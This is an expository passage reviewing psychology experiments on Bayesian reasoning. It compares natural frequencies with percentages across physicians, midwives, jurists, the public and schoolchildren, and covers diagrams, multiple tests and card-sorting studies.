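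The other change was to explain why healthy people test positive. Krynski and Tenenbaum had reported in 2007 that about 45% of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology solved a mammography problem in percentages when they read that harmless cysts caused the false positives, compared with about 25% without that explanation. Other researchers could not fully repeat the result. Sirota and colleagues told participants that the diabetes test sometimes detects harmless gene variants, and 3.5% solved the problem. In the third experiment, they combined this explanation and the question about the same people with the improved wording, and 12.3% solved the problem. That was not reliably better than the 9.6% for the improved wording alone.

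The errors in these experiments differ from the ones from Regensburg. In the fifth experiment, 181 people answered "15 out of 10,000", which is the base rate, and 53 answered "12 out of 10,000". Neither answer requires converting anything into probabilities. A habit from school may explain why trainee mathematics teachers fail, but it is less likely to explain why members of the public copy two numbers from the text.

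Copying the base rate can produce a nearly correct answer by accident. In the first experiment, people who did this missed the correct answer by less than one percentage point. For the seventh experiment, Sirota and colleagues chose a base rate of 1% and a correct answer of 29%. With natural frequencies in the standard wording, the median error was 27.8 points, exactly the error of someone who answers 1%. A patient who copied the base rate would underestimate the risk after a positive test as badly as Eddy's physicians overestimated it.

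### Wording and format in earlier experiments

Natural frequencies did reliably better than probabilities about a single person only when the problem also had the improved wording. In the seventh experiment, with the standard wording, 8 of 199 people solved the problem in natural frequencies and 1 of 208 solved it in probabilities (p = 0.037). This difference met the usual threshold of 0.05 but not the threshold of 0.017 that Sirota and colleagues had set because they were making three comparisons. With so few correct answers in either group, a real difference between the formats would also be hard to detect.

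These results raise a question about earlier experiments, because researchers who changed the format usually changed the sentences too. In the 1995 mammography problem, the percentage version has a conditional sentence about one woman: if she has breast cancer, the probability of a positive mammogram is 80%. The natural frequency version has a direct statement: 8 of every 10 women with breast cancer will get a positive mammogram. Some of the difference between 16% and 46% could come from the simpler sentence. Sirota and colleagues recommend using the same sentence in both versions and changing only the numbers.

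Other evidence suggests that simpler sentences cannot account for most of the difference. When Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replaced the probabilities for one person with percentages of groups in their Konstanz study, scores did not improve. In the sixth experiment by Sirota and colleagues, natural frequencies kept a large advantage over normalised numbers even when both versions used the improved wording. The multiplications in the normalised version were easy, such as 80% of 10%. Clear wording seems to help people find the right groups, but with normalised numbers they still have to adjust for the base rate.

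Differences in wording also make it hard to compare scores across studies. The "standard" wording used by Sirota and colleagues comes from two earlier studies of medical screening and is not typical of the literature. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's phrase "women with breast cancer" already put the group next to its numbers, as the improved wording does. Zhu and Gigerenzer (2006) used an even simpler text, in which 8 of 10 liars and 9 of the other 90 people have a red nose. Equally able participants will score much higher on a text like this than on the long text about diabetes. But the participants have usually differed between studies too, so we cannot attribute the whole gap between 46% in Salzburg and about 2% in the United Kingdom to wording.

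Sirota and colleagues did not reword the problems about one person's probability. To measure the separate effects of wording and format, researchers would still have to test both formats in both wordings on people from the same population. They would also need a problem that more than one or two people in a hundred can solve even in its hardest version.

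## Doctors, midwives, lawyers, children and the public

Success with natural frequencies depends on the reader as well as the wording. German physicians solved nearly half of the problems in this format, while a group of British midwives solved none. Differences in the tasks and scoring explain some of the gap, but experiments that gave several groups the same problem also found large differences between them.

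### Physicians and medical students

For Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998), an interviewer visited 51 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf, mostly at their workplaces. Three would not give numerical estimates. The other 48 had practised for an average of 14 years and ranged from beginners to directors of clinics.

Each physician judged what a positive result meant on four tests: a mammogram for breast cancer, a stool test for colorectal cancer, a blood test for a spinal disease and a test of newborns for a metabolic disorder. Two of the problems used percentages and two used natural frequencies, all with the standard menu. The physicians reasoned correctly in 10% of cases with percentages and in 46% with natural frequencies.

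In the colorectal cancer problem, 0.3% of people have cancer, 50% of people with cancer test positive, and 3% of people without cancer also test positive, so a person who tests positive has a 4.8% chance of having cancer. Gigerenzer, Multmeier and colleagues (2021) report in *Do Children Have Bayesian Intuitions?* that the 24 physicians who read these percentages gave answers from 1% to 99%. The most common answer was 50%, and only one physician answered correctly. In natural frequencies, out of 10,000 people, 15 of the 30 with cancer test positive and so do 300 of the 9,970 without it, which means that 15 of the 315 people who test positive have cancer.

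*How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts* (Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 2004) describes a typical participant, a 59-year-old dermatologist who directed a university clinic. Given the mammography problem in percentages, he added the hit rate to the false-alarm rate, got 90% and said, "Oh, what nonsense. I can't do it." Given the colorectal problem in natural frequencies, he said, "But that's so easy," and solved it. Familiarity with the tests did not explain the difference. He failed the spinal disease problem in percentages although he had performed that test himself, and he solved the newborn problem in natural frequencies although he had never advised parents about that test.

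Six physicians said that they could not deal with numbers, but they did as well as their colleagues when problems were stated in natural frequencies. As a group, the physicians spent 25% more time on problems stated in percentages than on those stated in natural frequencies.

Their mistakes also depended on the format. Each format produced 96 answers:

| How the physicians reached their answer | Percentages | Natural frequencies |
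|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 10 | 44 |
| Hit rate alone | 18 | 5 |
| Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | 20 | 5 |
| Base rate alone | 1 | 15 |
| Share of all people who test positive | 0 | 9 |
| Other or unidentified | 47 | 18 |

When given percentages, the physicians tended to ignore the base rate. Those who reasoned incorrectly with natural frequencies often used only the base rate. This brought their answers closer to the correct ones on average, because the correct answers were mostly low. Answers from incorrect reasoning were off by an average of 51 percentage points with percentages and 29 points with natural frequencies.

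Medical students did somewhat better. In *Communicating Statistical Information*, Hoffrage, Lindsey and colleagues (2000) gave the same four problems to 96 people in Berlin and Heidelberg, nearly all advanced students. With the standard menu, 18% of answers were correct when the problems used percentages and 57% when they used natural frequencies. With the short menu, the figures were 50% and 68%.

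Younger physicians also did better than older ones. Across the two formats, those aged 40 or under reasoned correctly in 35% of cases, and older physicians in 21%. More of the younger generation had learned Bayes' rule, but this does not seem to explain the difference. On standard problems in percentages, medical students who had heard of the rule were right in 19% of cases, compared with 17% for those who had not. Jacobs notes that even economists who know the theorem can find test results hard to interpret.

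These experiments do not show what professionals tell their clients. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Ebert (1998) studied counselling at 20 German public health centres, where one of them posed as a client and took an HIV test. Among 10,000 heterosexual men with no known risk factor, about one had the virus and would almost certainly test positive. About one of the uninfected men would also test positive, so a positive result meant a chance of infection of roughly 50%. Fifteen of the 20 counsellors told their client that the chance was 99.9% or 100%, and none of the 20 used natural frequencies.

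### Obstetricians, midwives and pregnant women

Bramwell, West and Salmon (2006) gave a problem about a blood test for Down syndrome to four groups of about 40 people each: obstetricians, midwives, pregnant women and the companions who had come with them to a British maternity hospital. In percentages, 1% of babies have the syndrome, and the test is positive for 90% of affected babies and 1% of unaffected babies. In natural frequencies, 100 of 10,000 babies are affected. Of these, 90 test positive, as do 99 of the other 9,900. The probability that a baby who tests positive is affected is therefore 90 out of 189, or 47.6%. The researchers accepted any answer from 45% to 50%.

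Overall, 24% of people answered correctly with natural frequencies and 6% with percentages, but only the obstetricians benefited. Across both formats, 43% of the obstetricians answered correctly, compared with 9% of the pregnant women and none of the midwives.

The midwives' result shows that working with pregnant women does not by itself teach people to interpret a screening test. It is weaker evidence that natural frequencies cannot help midwives, because only about 20 midwives saw each format. Even if one midwife in ten could solve the problem in natural frequencies, a group of 20 would give no correct answers about one time in eight.

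Later work on prenatal screening was more encouraging. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* (West and Brase, 2023), people interpreted the results of tests for three genetic conditions, including Down syndrome, significantly better with natural frequencies than with percentages. They did not rate natural frequencies as more useful, however, so hospitals might not find out which leaflet patients understand better by asking which they prefer.

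The form of the question matters for these readers as well. Pighin, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015) asked women interested in prenatal testing for the probability that a particular fetus had an anomaly, and they answered incorrectly. But they correctly divided the cases into those with and without an anomaly when asked to, whatever their skill with numbers. Girotto and Gonzalez had found a similar benefit when they asked students for two counts instead of one probability.

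### Law students and jurists

A court that hears DNA evidence faces much the same problem as a clinic. Suppose one of a million men left a trace at a crime scene, and 1 in 100,000 of the others would match it by coincidence. A prosecutor could say that an innocent man has only a 0.001% chance of matching, which sounds like near-certain proof of guilt. In natural frequencies, about 11 of the million men match, and one of them left the trace. Without other evidence, a matching man has about a 9% chance of being the source.

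In *Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence*, Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2003) looked for a way to help judges and jurors understand such evidence. According to Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, the share of correct inferences in experiments with law students and jurists rose from 3% with probabilities to 45% with natural frequencies. The format also influenced some verdicts, since participants convicted more often when the same evidence was presented as probabilities.

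Lawyers have taken an interest in this research. In the O. J. Simpson trial, the defence blocked a DNA expert's report that gave the strength of the matches as probabilities and likelihood ratios, so the prosecution had to present frequencies instead.

### The dispute over the general public

Physicians and law students have spent years in higher education, but many members of the public lack the skills needed to solve problems in percentages. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a representative sample of Americans in which three in ten people did not know that 1% is the same as 10 in 1,000, and three quarters could not express 1 in 1,000 as a percentage. Natural frequencies avoid these conversions, so one might expect the public to benefit most from them.

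Other studies have found little benefit from natural frequencies. Siegrist and Keller's *Natural Frequencies and Bayesian Reasoning* (2011) examined the influence of education and of the problem's subject, and reported only small benefits for the general population. In *Natural frequencies do not foster public understanding of medical test results* (2016), Pighin, Gonzalez and colleagues concluded that the format had helped at most a fifth of the patients and health service users in every sample but one. They repeated the study that was the exception with people recruited online, and attributed its large benefit to the original scoring method.

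In a second experiment, Pighin and colleagues found that natural frequencies could lead people to an incorrect judgment, and that this happened less often with probabilities for a single person. They warned that natural frequencies could make it harder for patients to make an informed decision.

McDowell, Galesic and Gigerenzer (2018), in *Natural Frequencies Do Foster Public Understanding of Medical Tests*, objected that this warning rested on a single problem and a crude scoring rule. The rule, which they call the "50%-Split", checks only whether an answer falls on the correct side of 50%. If the correct answer is 60% and the hit rate is 90%, someone who merely repeats the hit rate seems to have understood. When they applied the rule to 21 other problems, the results for 19 of them did not support Pighin and colleagues' conclusion. McDowell and colleagues preferred to measure how far each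 answer was from the correct one, and on that measure natural frequencies did better.

Scoring answers by their distance from the correct one also has a weakness, as the physicians' errors show. In the mammography problem, someone who copies the base rate of 1% is off by 7 percentage points and someone who copies the hit rate of 80% is off by 72, though neither has combined the base rate with the test result. Natural frequencies encourage people to copy the base rate, so they can reduce the average error for a rare disease without improving anyone's reasoning.

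A patient may still be better off with a guess of 1% than one of 80%, but this advantage disappears when the correct answer is well above the base rate, as in the last of the seven British experiments by Sirota and colleagues. The reply therefore refutes the claim that natural frequencies generally mislead the public. It does not show that most people can work out the answer, and very few adults in those experiments could do so with the standard wording.

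Galesic, Gigerenzer and Straubinger (2009) found that natural frequencies also helped older people and people with low numeracy make better estimates about medical screening tests.

### Children in Beijing and Berlin

Zhu and Gigerenzer (2006) were the first psychologists to test whether children could solve Bayesian problems with numerical answers. They ran the study at ordinary elementary schools in Beijing. Thirty children, ten each from the fourth, fifth and sixth grades, received ten problems in percentages, and none of them solved any. When other children received natural frequencies, the average share of correct answers was 19% in the fourth grade, 39% in the fifth and 53% in the sixth. The sixth-graders did about as well as business students who had received percentages.

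The children's scores varied widely around the averages. More than half of the sixth-graders solved most or all of the problems in natural frequencies, while a third solved none. The results may also depend on the school system. Pighin, Girotto and Tentori (2017) gave Italian children five of the Beijing problems in natural frequencies, and very few answered correctly.

Gigerenzer and colleagues tried to make the task even easier with icon arrays, pictures in which a small symbol represents each case. They reasoned that natural frequencies still require a child to read whole numbers, choose the right two and add them, while an icon array only requires the child to count the right symbols.

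One of their problems is set at Harry Potter's school. Of 20 students, 5 have a magic wand, and 4 of those 5 have a magic hat. Of the 15 students without a wand, 12 have a hat. The child has to say how many of the students with a hat have a wand. The icon array shows all 20 students, sorted by what they own. Counting the hats gives 16, and 4 of those students have a wand.

With icon arrays, second-graders solved between 22% and 32% of the problems, and fourth-graders between 50% and 60%. Children with dyscalculia, a learning disorder that makes even simple arithmetic difficult, solved 50%, about as many as children without it. Seventh-graders solved about two thirds of the problems with natural frequencies alone.

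Those seventh-graders scored higher than the Salzburg students had in 1995, but they worked with easier numbers. The magic wand problem is also unusual because 80% of the students have a hat whether or not they own a wand, so having a hat is no evidence of owning a wand. The correct answer, 4 out of 16, is therefore the same proportion as the base rate of 5 out of 20, and a child who copied the base rate would have the right proportion without revising anything.

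Gigerenzer and colleagues did not give the younger children percentages, to spare them a task that older children in Beijing had found impossible. The direct comparison of formats in children therefore comes from the Beijing schools. The Berlin experiments add evidence that children can find the relevant groups and count them before they have learned anything about probability. This fits the ecological rationality account, which stresses counting, and the nested sets account equally well, since an icon array shows the subsets.

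### Do natural frequencies help mainly numerate people?

Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students with both formats. Natural frequencies improved the results overall, but mainly among students with high numeracy. Chapman and Liu concluded that the format helps only people who have a certain level of skill with numbers.

Other results suggest that natural frequencies help people at every level of numeracy. Galesic and colleagues found a benefit among people with low numeracy. West and Brase found that, within each format, people did better if they were more numerate or were good at picturing shapes and their positions (visuospatial ability). This shows that numeracy matters, but not that only numerate people benefit from natural frequencies.

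The disagreement over which group benefits more is partly about how to measure the gain. In McDowell and Jacobs's pooled data, natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers by 36 percentage points among numerate people and 22 among the less numerate, but the odds of a correct answer rose about sixfold among the numerate and more than eightfold among the less numerate.

This ambiguity is greatest when scores with percentages are close to zero. Suppose that natural frequencies multiply everyone's odds of success by 7:

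| | Percentages | Natural frequencies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less numerate people | 1% | 7% | 6 points |
| More numerate people | 15% | 55% | 40 points |

Natural frequencies multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor in both groups. But with 50 less numerate people in each format, the researcher would expect about one correct answer with percentages and three or four with natural frequencies, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A test of the gains in percentage points would then suggest that natural frequencies help only people above a threshold of numeracy.

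Very low scores can also hide a real difference between groups. If almost nobody solves a problem in either format, both groups will seem to gain nothing, even if one would have gained much more than the other with a simpler text. Johnson and Tubau compared long and short texts and found that numeracy mattered only with the long one, which also suggests that the difficulty of the text can change the apparent role of numeracy. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to use problems that some less numerate people can solve even in percentages, and report the results in both percentage points and odds.

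The children with dyscalculia succeeded when the only arithmetic was counting, which makes a general threshold less plausible. But they had pictures, and printed leaflets that use natural frequencies usually don't include any.

### Working memory and cognitive reflection

Working memory is the ability to keep information in mind while using it. In *The Effects of Working Memory and Probability Format on Bayesian Reasoning*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2020) tested it by asking Chinese college students to remember words while checking sums. They divided 72 students into two equal groups by the number of words recalled (about 54 out of 60 in one group and 44 in the other). Each student then solved five problems from the Beijing study in one of the two formats.

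Students with better working memory solved more problems, and they did reliably better with natural frequencies than with percentages. Among the other students, the difference between the formats was too small to rule out chance. Yin and colleagues had excluded 48 of the original 120 participants, mostly for interrupted sessions or too many errors on the sums, so even the students with weaker working memory were fairly capable.

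In a second experiment, with 124 students, they occupied working memory directly. Some students had to remember a string of letters while they solved two Bayesian problems and recall it afterwards. Others only had to recognise the letters, and a third group had no letters to remember. Natural frequencies helped the students with no letters and those with the recognition task, but gave no reliable advantage to students who had to recall the string.

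De Neys had proposed this kind of experiment to test for an automatic mechanism, and the result is evidence against one. It supports the nested sets account, as does the earlier finding by Sirota and colleagues that people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test did better on Bayesian problems.

The ecological rationality account can accommodate these results if its proponents drop the claim that the process is automatic. Even the short calculation requires a reader to find two numbers in a text, remember them and add them. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's argument about simpler arithmetic implies only that natural frequencies require less effort than percentages. Brase's version also allows for deliberate effort when people turn the written problem into a suitable form.

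Low scores with percentages also make this evidence hard to interpret. Students given percentages already get few answers right, so having to remember letters as well can't lower their scores as much as it can for students given natural frequencies. A task that makes all reasoning harder would therefore shrink the gap between the formats, even if natural frequencies required no extra working memory. The experiment shows that people need working memory to benefit from natural frequencies, but not that they need more of it than they would for percentages.

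### Who has not taken part

Most of the evidence comes from university students and professionals in Europe, North America and Israel, and the studies of professionals are small. *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, an online randomised trial, counted six earlier trials with health professionals, four of which had fewer than 300 participants. The 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf were not a random sample of German doctors, and those most uncomfortable with numbers may have been least willing to take part.

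The experiments in China widen the range of countries but add mostly schoolchildren and university students. None of the groups described here consisted of adults with little schooling in a poor country, and the two main accounts do not clearly predict how such adults would perform. They might gain the most from natural frequencies, because counting requires less schooling than percentages do. But they might gain very little from a written problem, because they would first have to understand a text that many adults in the United Kingdom cannot follow. Reading out the counts or showing the cases one by one would remove that obstacle, but most of these experiments used printed totals.

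## Diagrams, several tests and other kinds of question

Most of the experiments so far used a short text about one disease and one test. But doctors and patients also look at diagrams, combine the results of several tests and ask other questions about the same numbers. Natural frequencies keep their advantage in some of these tasks and lose it in others, mostly depending on how much work the reader still has to do.

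### Tree diagrams

A tree diagram divides a population into people with and without the disease, then divides each group by test result. In a frequency tree for the mammography problem, 10,000 women split into 100 with cancer and 9,900 without. The bottom row shows 80 true positives, 20 false negatives, 950 false positives and 8,950 true negatives, and the reader still has to add the 80 to the 950. A probability tree has percentages along its branches, such as 1% for cancer and 80% for a positive test, so the reader has to multiply along the branches before adding.

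Binder, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, compared these trees with ordinary texts. They gave 111 medical students four problems, about HIV, breast cancer, rubella and trisomy (a chromosome disorder). Each student saw one problem in each of the four presentations below. The trees replaced the text that gave the numbers. Students had calculators and no time limit, but knew the computer was recording their time.

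| | Correct answers | Median time, all answers | Median time, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages, text | 6% | 4 min 36 s | 9 min 59 s |
| Percentages, tree | 22% | 5 min 0 s | 5 min 47 s |
| Natural frequencies, text | 42% | 4 min 36 s | 4 min 13 s |
| Natural frequencies, tree | 60% | 2 min 56 s | 2 min 55 s |

Students had to get both numbers in "80 out of 1,030" exactly right but could round a percentage to a whole point, so the scoring did not favour natural frequencies.

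With text alone, the median time was the same in both formats, so natural frequencies made students more accurate but not faster. The ten minutes for a correct answer with percentages is a rough figure, because only about seven of the 111 students (6%) answered correctly. Binder and colleagues also divided the median time by the share of correct answers. The result is the expected wait for the first correct answer if students worked on the same version one after another. It was 1 hour 17 minutes for percentages in a text and just under 5 minutes for the frequency tree. Most of this difference comes from accuracy, which differed tenfold, while the median times differed by less than a factor of two.

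Probability trees are less certain to help. In *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* (Binder, Krauss and colleagues, 2018), 388 medical students in Regensburg solved problems with two tests, such as a mammogram followed by an ultrasound scan. Frequency trees improved their performance, especially with the relevant branches highlighted. Probability trees did not, even when the researchers highlighted the relevant branches or removed all the others. Yet schools and universities mostly teach trees with probabilities on the branches.

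Other kinds of diagram also sometimes fail to help, despite the average gain of more than 20 points in the 2017 meta-analysis. Cui and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which only 20% of people solved the mammography problem and diagrams did not reliably help, although 89% said they had used them.

### Several tests, results or diseases

In 1998 the psychologist Dominic Massaro doubted that natural frequencies would work with even two tests, because people could not remember how often every combination of results had occurred. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, tested this by giving written problems to 64 advanced medical students in Berlin, who worked without calculators.

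One problem added an ultrasound scan to the mammogram. The scan is positive for 95% of women with breast cancer and 4% of women without it. With percentages, the solver has to extend the calculation for each group:

- cancer and two positive results: 0.01 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.0076
- no cancer and two positive results: 0.99 × 0.096 × 0.04 ≈ 0.0038
- posterior probability: 0.0076 / (0.0076 + 0.0038) ≈ 67%

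In natural frequencies, 76 of the 80 women with cancer and a positive mammogram also have a positive scan, as do 38 of the 950 women with a false-positive mammogram. Of the 114 women (76 + 38) who test positive twice, 76 have cancer. The second test makes the text longer, but the solver still needs only one addition and one division.

The other problems involved a mammogram whose result could also be unclear, a test that could detect either of two types of hepatitis (which gave three hypotheses, counting no hepatitis), and an unnamed disease with three tests. Across the four problems, students solved 7% with percentages and 45% with natural frequencies. The largest gain, from 1% to 59%, was on the unclear-mammogram problem. The other three gains were about 30 percentage points each. The problem with three tests seemed no harder than the one with two.

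Hoffrage and colleagues compared this average gain of 38 points with the 30-point gain in Salzburg and concluded that complexity weakens the effect only slightly. A fairer comparison is with the medical students from Berlin and Heidelberg who had solved 18% of standard one-test problems with percentages and 57% with natural frequencies. Both scores were about 11 or 12 points lower on the complex problems, so the gap was almost the same.

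In the two-test problem, however, the two texts gave slightly different information. The percentages described each test separately. To multiply 80% by 95%, a solver has to assume that, among women with cancer, those with a positive mammogram are no more likely than the others to have a positive scan. The natural frequency text gave the number of women with both results, so readers did not need this assumption. Some of the gap in this problem may come from the missing information rather than the format.

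### What carried over from a simple example

Hoffrage and colleagues then gave another 78 medical students a two-page explanation of the ordinary mammography problem. The students kept the sheet while they solved the problem with the unclear result and the one with two tests. There were three versions of the explanation, with 25 to 27 students each:

| Explanation of the simple problem | Format of the new problems | Correct, unclear result | Correct, two tests |
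|---|---|---|---|
| Put the percentages into Bayes' theorem | Percentages | 18% | 22% |
| Turn the percentages into a frequency tree | Percentages | 40% | 40% |
| Put natural frequencies into a tree | Natural frequencies | 73% | 81% |

The students in the first experiment, who were given no explanation, solved 1% and 6% of these problems with percentages, and 59% and 38% with natural frequencies. All three explanations seem to have helped, although the comparison is between different groups of students. Natural frequencies and a tree brought the largest gain on the problem with two tests. The students' notes showed that they found it easier to add another row to the tree for a second test than to fit a third result into an existing row.

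The last row of the table combines the effects of better teaching and easier test problems. Comparing the two groups tested on percentages isolates the effect of the teaching. Students taught to turn the numbers into a tree gave about twice as many correct answers as those taught the formula, but there were so few students that the difference could be due to chance. The students also had the sheet in front of them during the test, so the experiment could not show whether they would remember the method.

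### When the tree becomes too large

Hoffrage and colleagues agree with Massaro that trees must fail at some point as tests are added. Each additional test with two possible results doubles the number of groups in the bottom row. With two hypotheses and *n* tests there are 2 × 2ⁿ groups, which means 8 with two tests, 2,048 with ten, and more than two million with twenty. Printing so many numbers would be impractical, and most combinations of results would describe very few real patients, so the proportions would be unreliable.

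As an alternative, Hoffrage and colleagues recommend "fast-and-frugal trees", which replace the exact probability with a few yes-or-no questions answered in order. In their example of 89 patients with severe chest pain, the 33 with a particular change in the electrocardiogram are classified as high risk. Of the others, the 29 whose main symptom is not chest pain are classified as low risk. A final question about other symptoms divides the remaining patients into 17 at high risk and 10 at low risk. Fifteen of the 50 high-risk patients had a heart attack, and none of the 39 low-risk patients did. Hoffrage and colleagues derived the tree from these same patients, so it might miss some heart attacks in a new group.

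### A question that favours percentages

The extra tests changed the number of facts, but students still had to find the probability of a disease given some results. Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024), in *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, asked 335 university students in Bavaria only for joint probabilities, such as the chance that a woman has breast cancer and also tests positive. One of their two problems had these numbers:

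| | Percentages | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 2% | 200 of 10,000 |
| Positive results among women with cancer | 80% | 160 of 200 |
| Positive results among women without cancer | 10% | 980 of 9,800 |
| How likely is cancer if the test is positive? | (2% × 80%) / (2% × 80% + 98% × 10%) ≈ 14% | 160 out of 160 + 980 |
| How likely are cancer and a positive test together? | 2% × 80% = 1.6% | 160 out of 10,000 |

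Natural frequencies save most of the arithmetic on the first question, as usual, but only one multiplication on the second, which the students could easily do with their calculators. The second question also requires the solver to take the 160 from one sentence and the 10,000 from another. Someone who instead uses two numbers that appear together in the text will answer "160 out of 200", which is the hit rate.

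Diagrams can further favour percentages over natural frequencies. A 2 × 2 table has a row for each state of health and a column for each test result. If the table uses percentages, the cell for cancer and a positive test contains the answer, 1.6%. If it uses natural frequencies, that cell contains 160, and the reader still has to find the total of 10,000 elsewhere in the table.

Stegmüller and colleagues compared a text, a table, an ordinary tree, a double tree and a net diagram. The double tree divides the same people by disease from the top and by test result from the bottom. The net diagram places the total in the middle and the four combinations of disease and test result at the corners. When the diagrams show percentages, the net includes the joint probabilities, while readers have to calculate them from either kind of tree.

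Each student answered four joint questions in percentages and four in natural frequencies. The table below shows these results as odds, next to the scores from an earlier experiment in *A New Visualization for Probabilistic Situations Containing Two Binary Events* (Binder, Krauss and Wiesner, 2020). An odds multiplier above 1 means students did better with natural frequencies.

| Presentation | Work needed with percentages | Correct with percentages, 2020 | Correct with natural frequencies, 2020 | Odds multiplier for natural frequencies, 2024 |
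|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Multiply | 16% | 22% | 0.3 |
| Tree | Multiply | Not reported | Not reported | 2.9 |
| Double tree | Multiply | 16% | 48% | 5.0 |
| Net diagram | Read off | 59% | 45% | 0.1 |
| 2 × 2 table | Read off | 78% | 52% | 0.3 |

As the amount of work would predict, natural frequencies helped with both kinds of tree, where readers of percentages had to multiply, and made performance worse with the table and the net, where those readers could read off the answer. The multipliers come from the coefficients of a statistical model that allows for differences between students, so they look more extreme than a simple comparison of scores would.

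The result for plain text is much less certain. Raw scores in 2024 were slightly higher with natural frequencies, as in 2020, but the model estimated better performance with percentages. Stegmüller and colleagues trust the model because it accounts for who answered each question and in what order. However, most students got either all four questions about a problem right or none, so a few able students in one group could have shifted the result considerably. The safest conclusion is that natural frequencies have no clear advantage for joint questions in a text.

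The scoring may also have contributed to the reversal. Students who saw percentages had to give one number, with some allowance for rounding, whereas those who saw natural frequencies had to give two exact ones. A student who correctly picked out the 160 but wrote the wrong total got no credit.

These results support Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's argument about simpler calculation more than the idea that people find counts easier in general. Students did not do better with 160 women in a table than with 1.6%, as they should have if counts were always easier.

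### Diagrams that contain the answer

Double trees and net diagrams can also contain the answer to an ordinary Bayesian question. In *Improving Diagnostic Efficiency with Frequency Double-Trees and Frequency Nets in Bayesian Reasoning* (2022), Kunzelmann, Binder and colleagues gave such diagrams to 142 medical students from several German universities. In one of the four problems, 5% of patients with a thyroid lump have cancer. A scan shows tiny calcium deposits in 40% of the patients with cancer and 12% of the others, so a patient with deposits has a 14.9% chance of cancer. The percentage diagrams showed 14.9% on one branch. The frequency diagrams showed 13,400 patients with deposits, 2,000 of whom had cancer.

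| | Correct answers | Median time, all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages, double tree | 73% | 2 min 50 s |
| Percentages, net diagram | 70% | 2 min 50 s |
| Natural frequencies, double tree | 80% | 2 min 14 s |
| Natural frequencies, net diagram | 80% | 2 min 28 s |

Natural frequencies had a statistically reliable advantage of 7 to 10 points, much smaller than the 36 to 38 points in the 2021 study with medical students. A smaller advantage is expected if natural frequencies help mainly by simplifying the calculation, because here the students had nothing left to calculate. The students also improved from one problem to the next, and the gap between the formats was larger on the first problem they saw.

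Binder, Krauss and Wiesner gave the same two types of diagram to students from various subjects, many of them in pharmacy. With percentages, 34% answered the Bayesian question correctly from either diagram. With natural frequencies, 60% did so from the double tree and 61% from the net. The simpler calculation cannot explain this difference, because the percentage diagrams already contained the answer. Most students given percentages must have had trouble recognising which one it was.

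Kunzelmann and colleagues suggest that medical students have already learned to distinguish the chance of disease after a positive test from the hit rate and from the joint probability. They did not test this, and their volunteers may have been unusually able. If they are right, natural frequencies shorten the calculation and also help people who confuse the percentages to see which groups to compare. The nested sets account explains the second benefit better.

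### Sorting playing cards

A printed diagram shows the cases already arranged, but in *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Vallée-Tourangeau, Abadie and Vallée-Tourangeau let people arrange the cases themselves. In one of their problems, 12 of 20 pupils watch too much television, and 6 of those 12 wear glasses, as do 2 of the other 8. The task is to say how many of the pupils with glasses watch too much television. The answer is 6 out of 8.

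Ninety people, nearly all students, solved three such problems in natural frequencies on paper. Half also received a pack of 20 cards for each problem. Each card stood for one pupil, with a television or a bicycle on one side and a child with or without glasses on the other. People with only the text got 52% of answers right, and those who also had the cards got 73%. The group with cards improved over the three problems and reached 84% on the last, while the text-only group did not reliably improve.

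The cards made an even larger difference when another 90 people read the problems in percentages. The share of correct answers was 9% without cards and 57% with them. But the pack contained the same 20 pupils as the natural frequency version, so participants could ignore the percentages and count. The result therefore does not show that people can reason well with percentages. The experimenters watched 27 people solve their first problem with cards, and 16 of them sorted the pack, counted the pupils with glasses and gave the right proportion. Three others counted the right pupils but divided by all 20 cards, which gave the joint probability, the most common mistake in Salzburg.

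Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues wondered whether the cards helped only because they made every group explicit, including the cyclists. In another experiment, they spelled out all the groups in the text instead. None of the 35 people given percentages solved the problem, with or without the extra information. With natural frequencies, 41% solved it using the shorter text and 28% using the complete one, a difference that could be due to chance.

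They also tested whether people need to move the cards or only see them. Forty psychology students solved three problems in natural frequencies. Half could handle the cards, while the other half saw a picture of the same cards and had to keep their hands still on the table. The students who moved the cards gave 77% correct answers, compared with 52% for the others. This result fits videos from a separate experiment, in which people who solved the problems spent more of their time rearranging the cards, while those who failed spent more time touching or holding them.

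Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues conclude that moving the cards is part of the reasoning, and that neither the nested sets account nor the ecological rationality account predicts this. A simpler explanation is that moving a card saves people from remembering which group it belongs to. The students with the picture had no pen and were not allowed to point at the cards while counting, which may have made the task unusually hard. In the experiments with packs of cards, the experimenter also told people that using cards had helped others, which could have encouraged them to try harder.

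Cui and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people sometimes did worse at Bayesian reasoning with interactive computer graphics than with static pictures. The effect of interactivity varied with people's spatial ability and with the graphic.

### Learning from one case at a time

People with cards could still see and count the whole sample at once, whereas Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's doctor in a society without writing met her patients one at a time.

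In *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021) argue that psychologists largely stopped studying this kind of learning after the early 1970s. Before then, participants typically watched a series of events, as in the experiments with poker chips. A 1967 review of more than 160 experiments concluded that probability theory was a good starting point for describing how people make such judgments. Kahneman and Tversky's followers mostly gave participants written descriptions instead. After analysing 604 experiments from both traditions, Lejarraga and Hertwig suggest that this change of method helped create the impression that people are poor statisticians.

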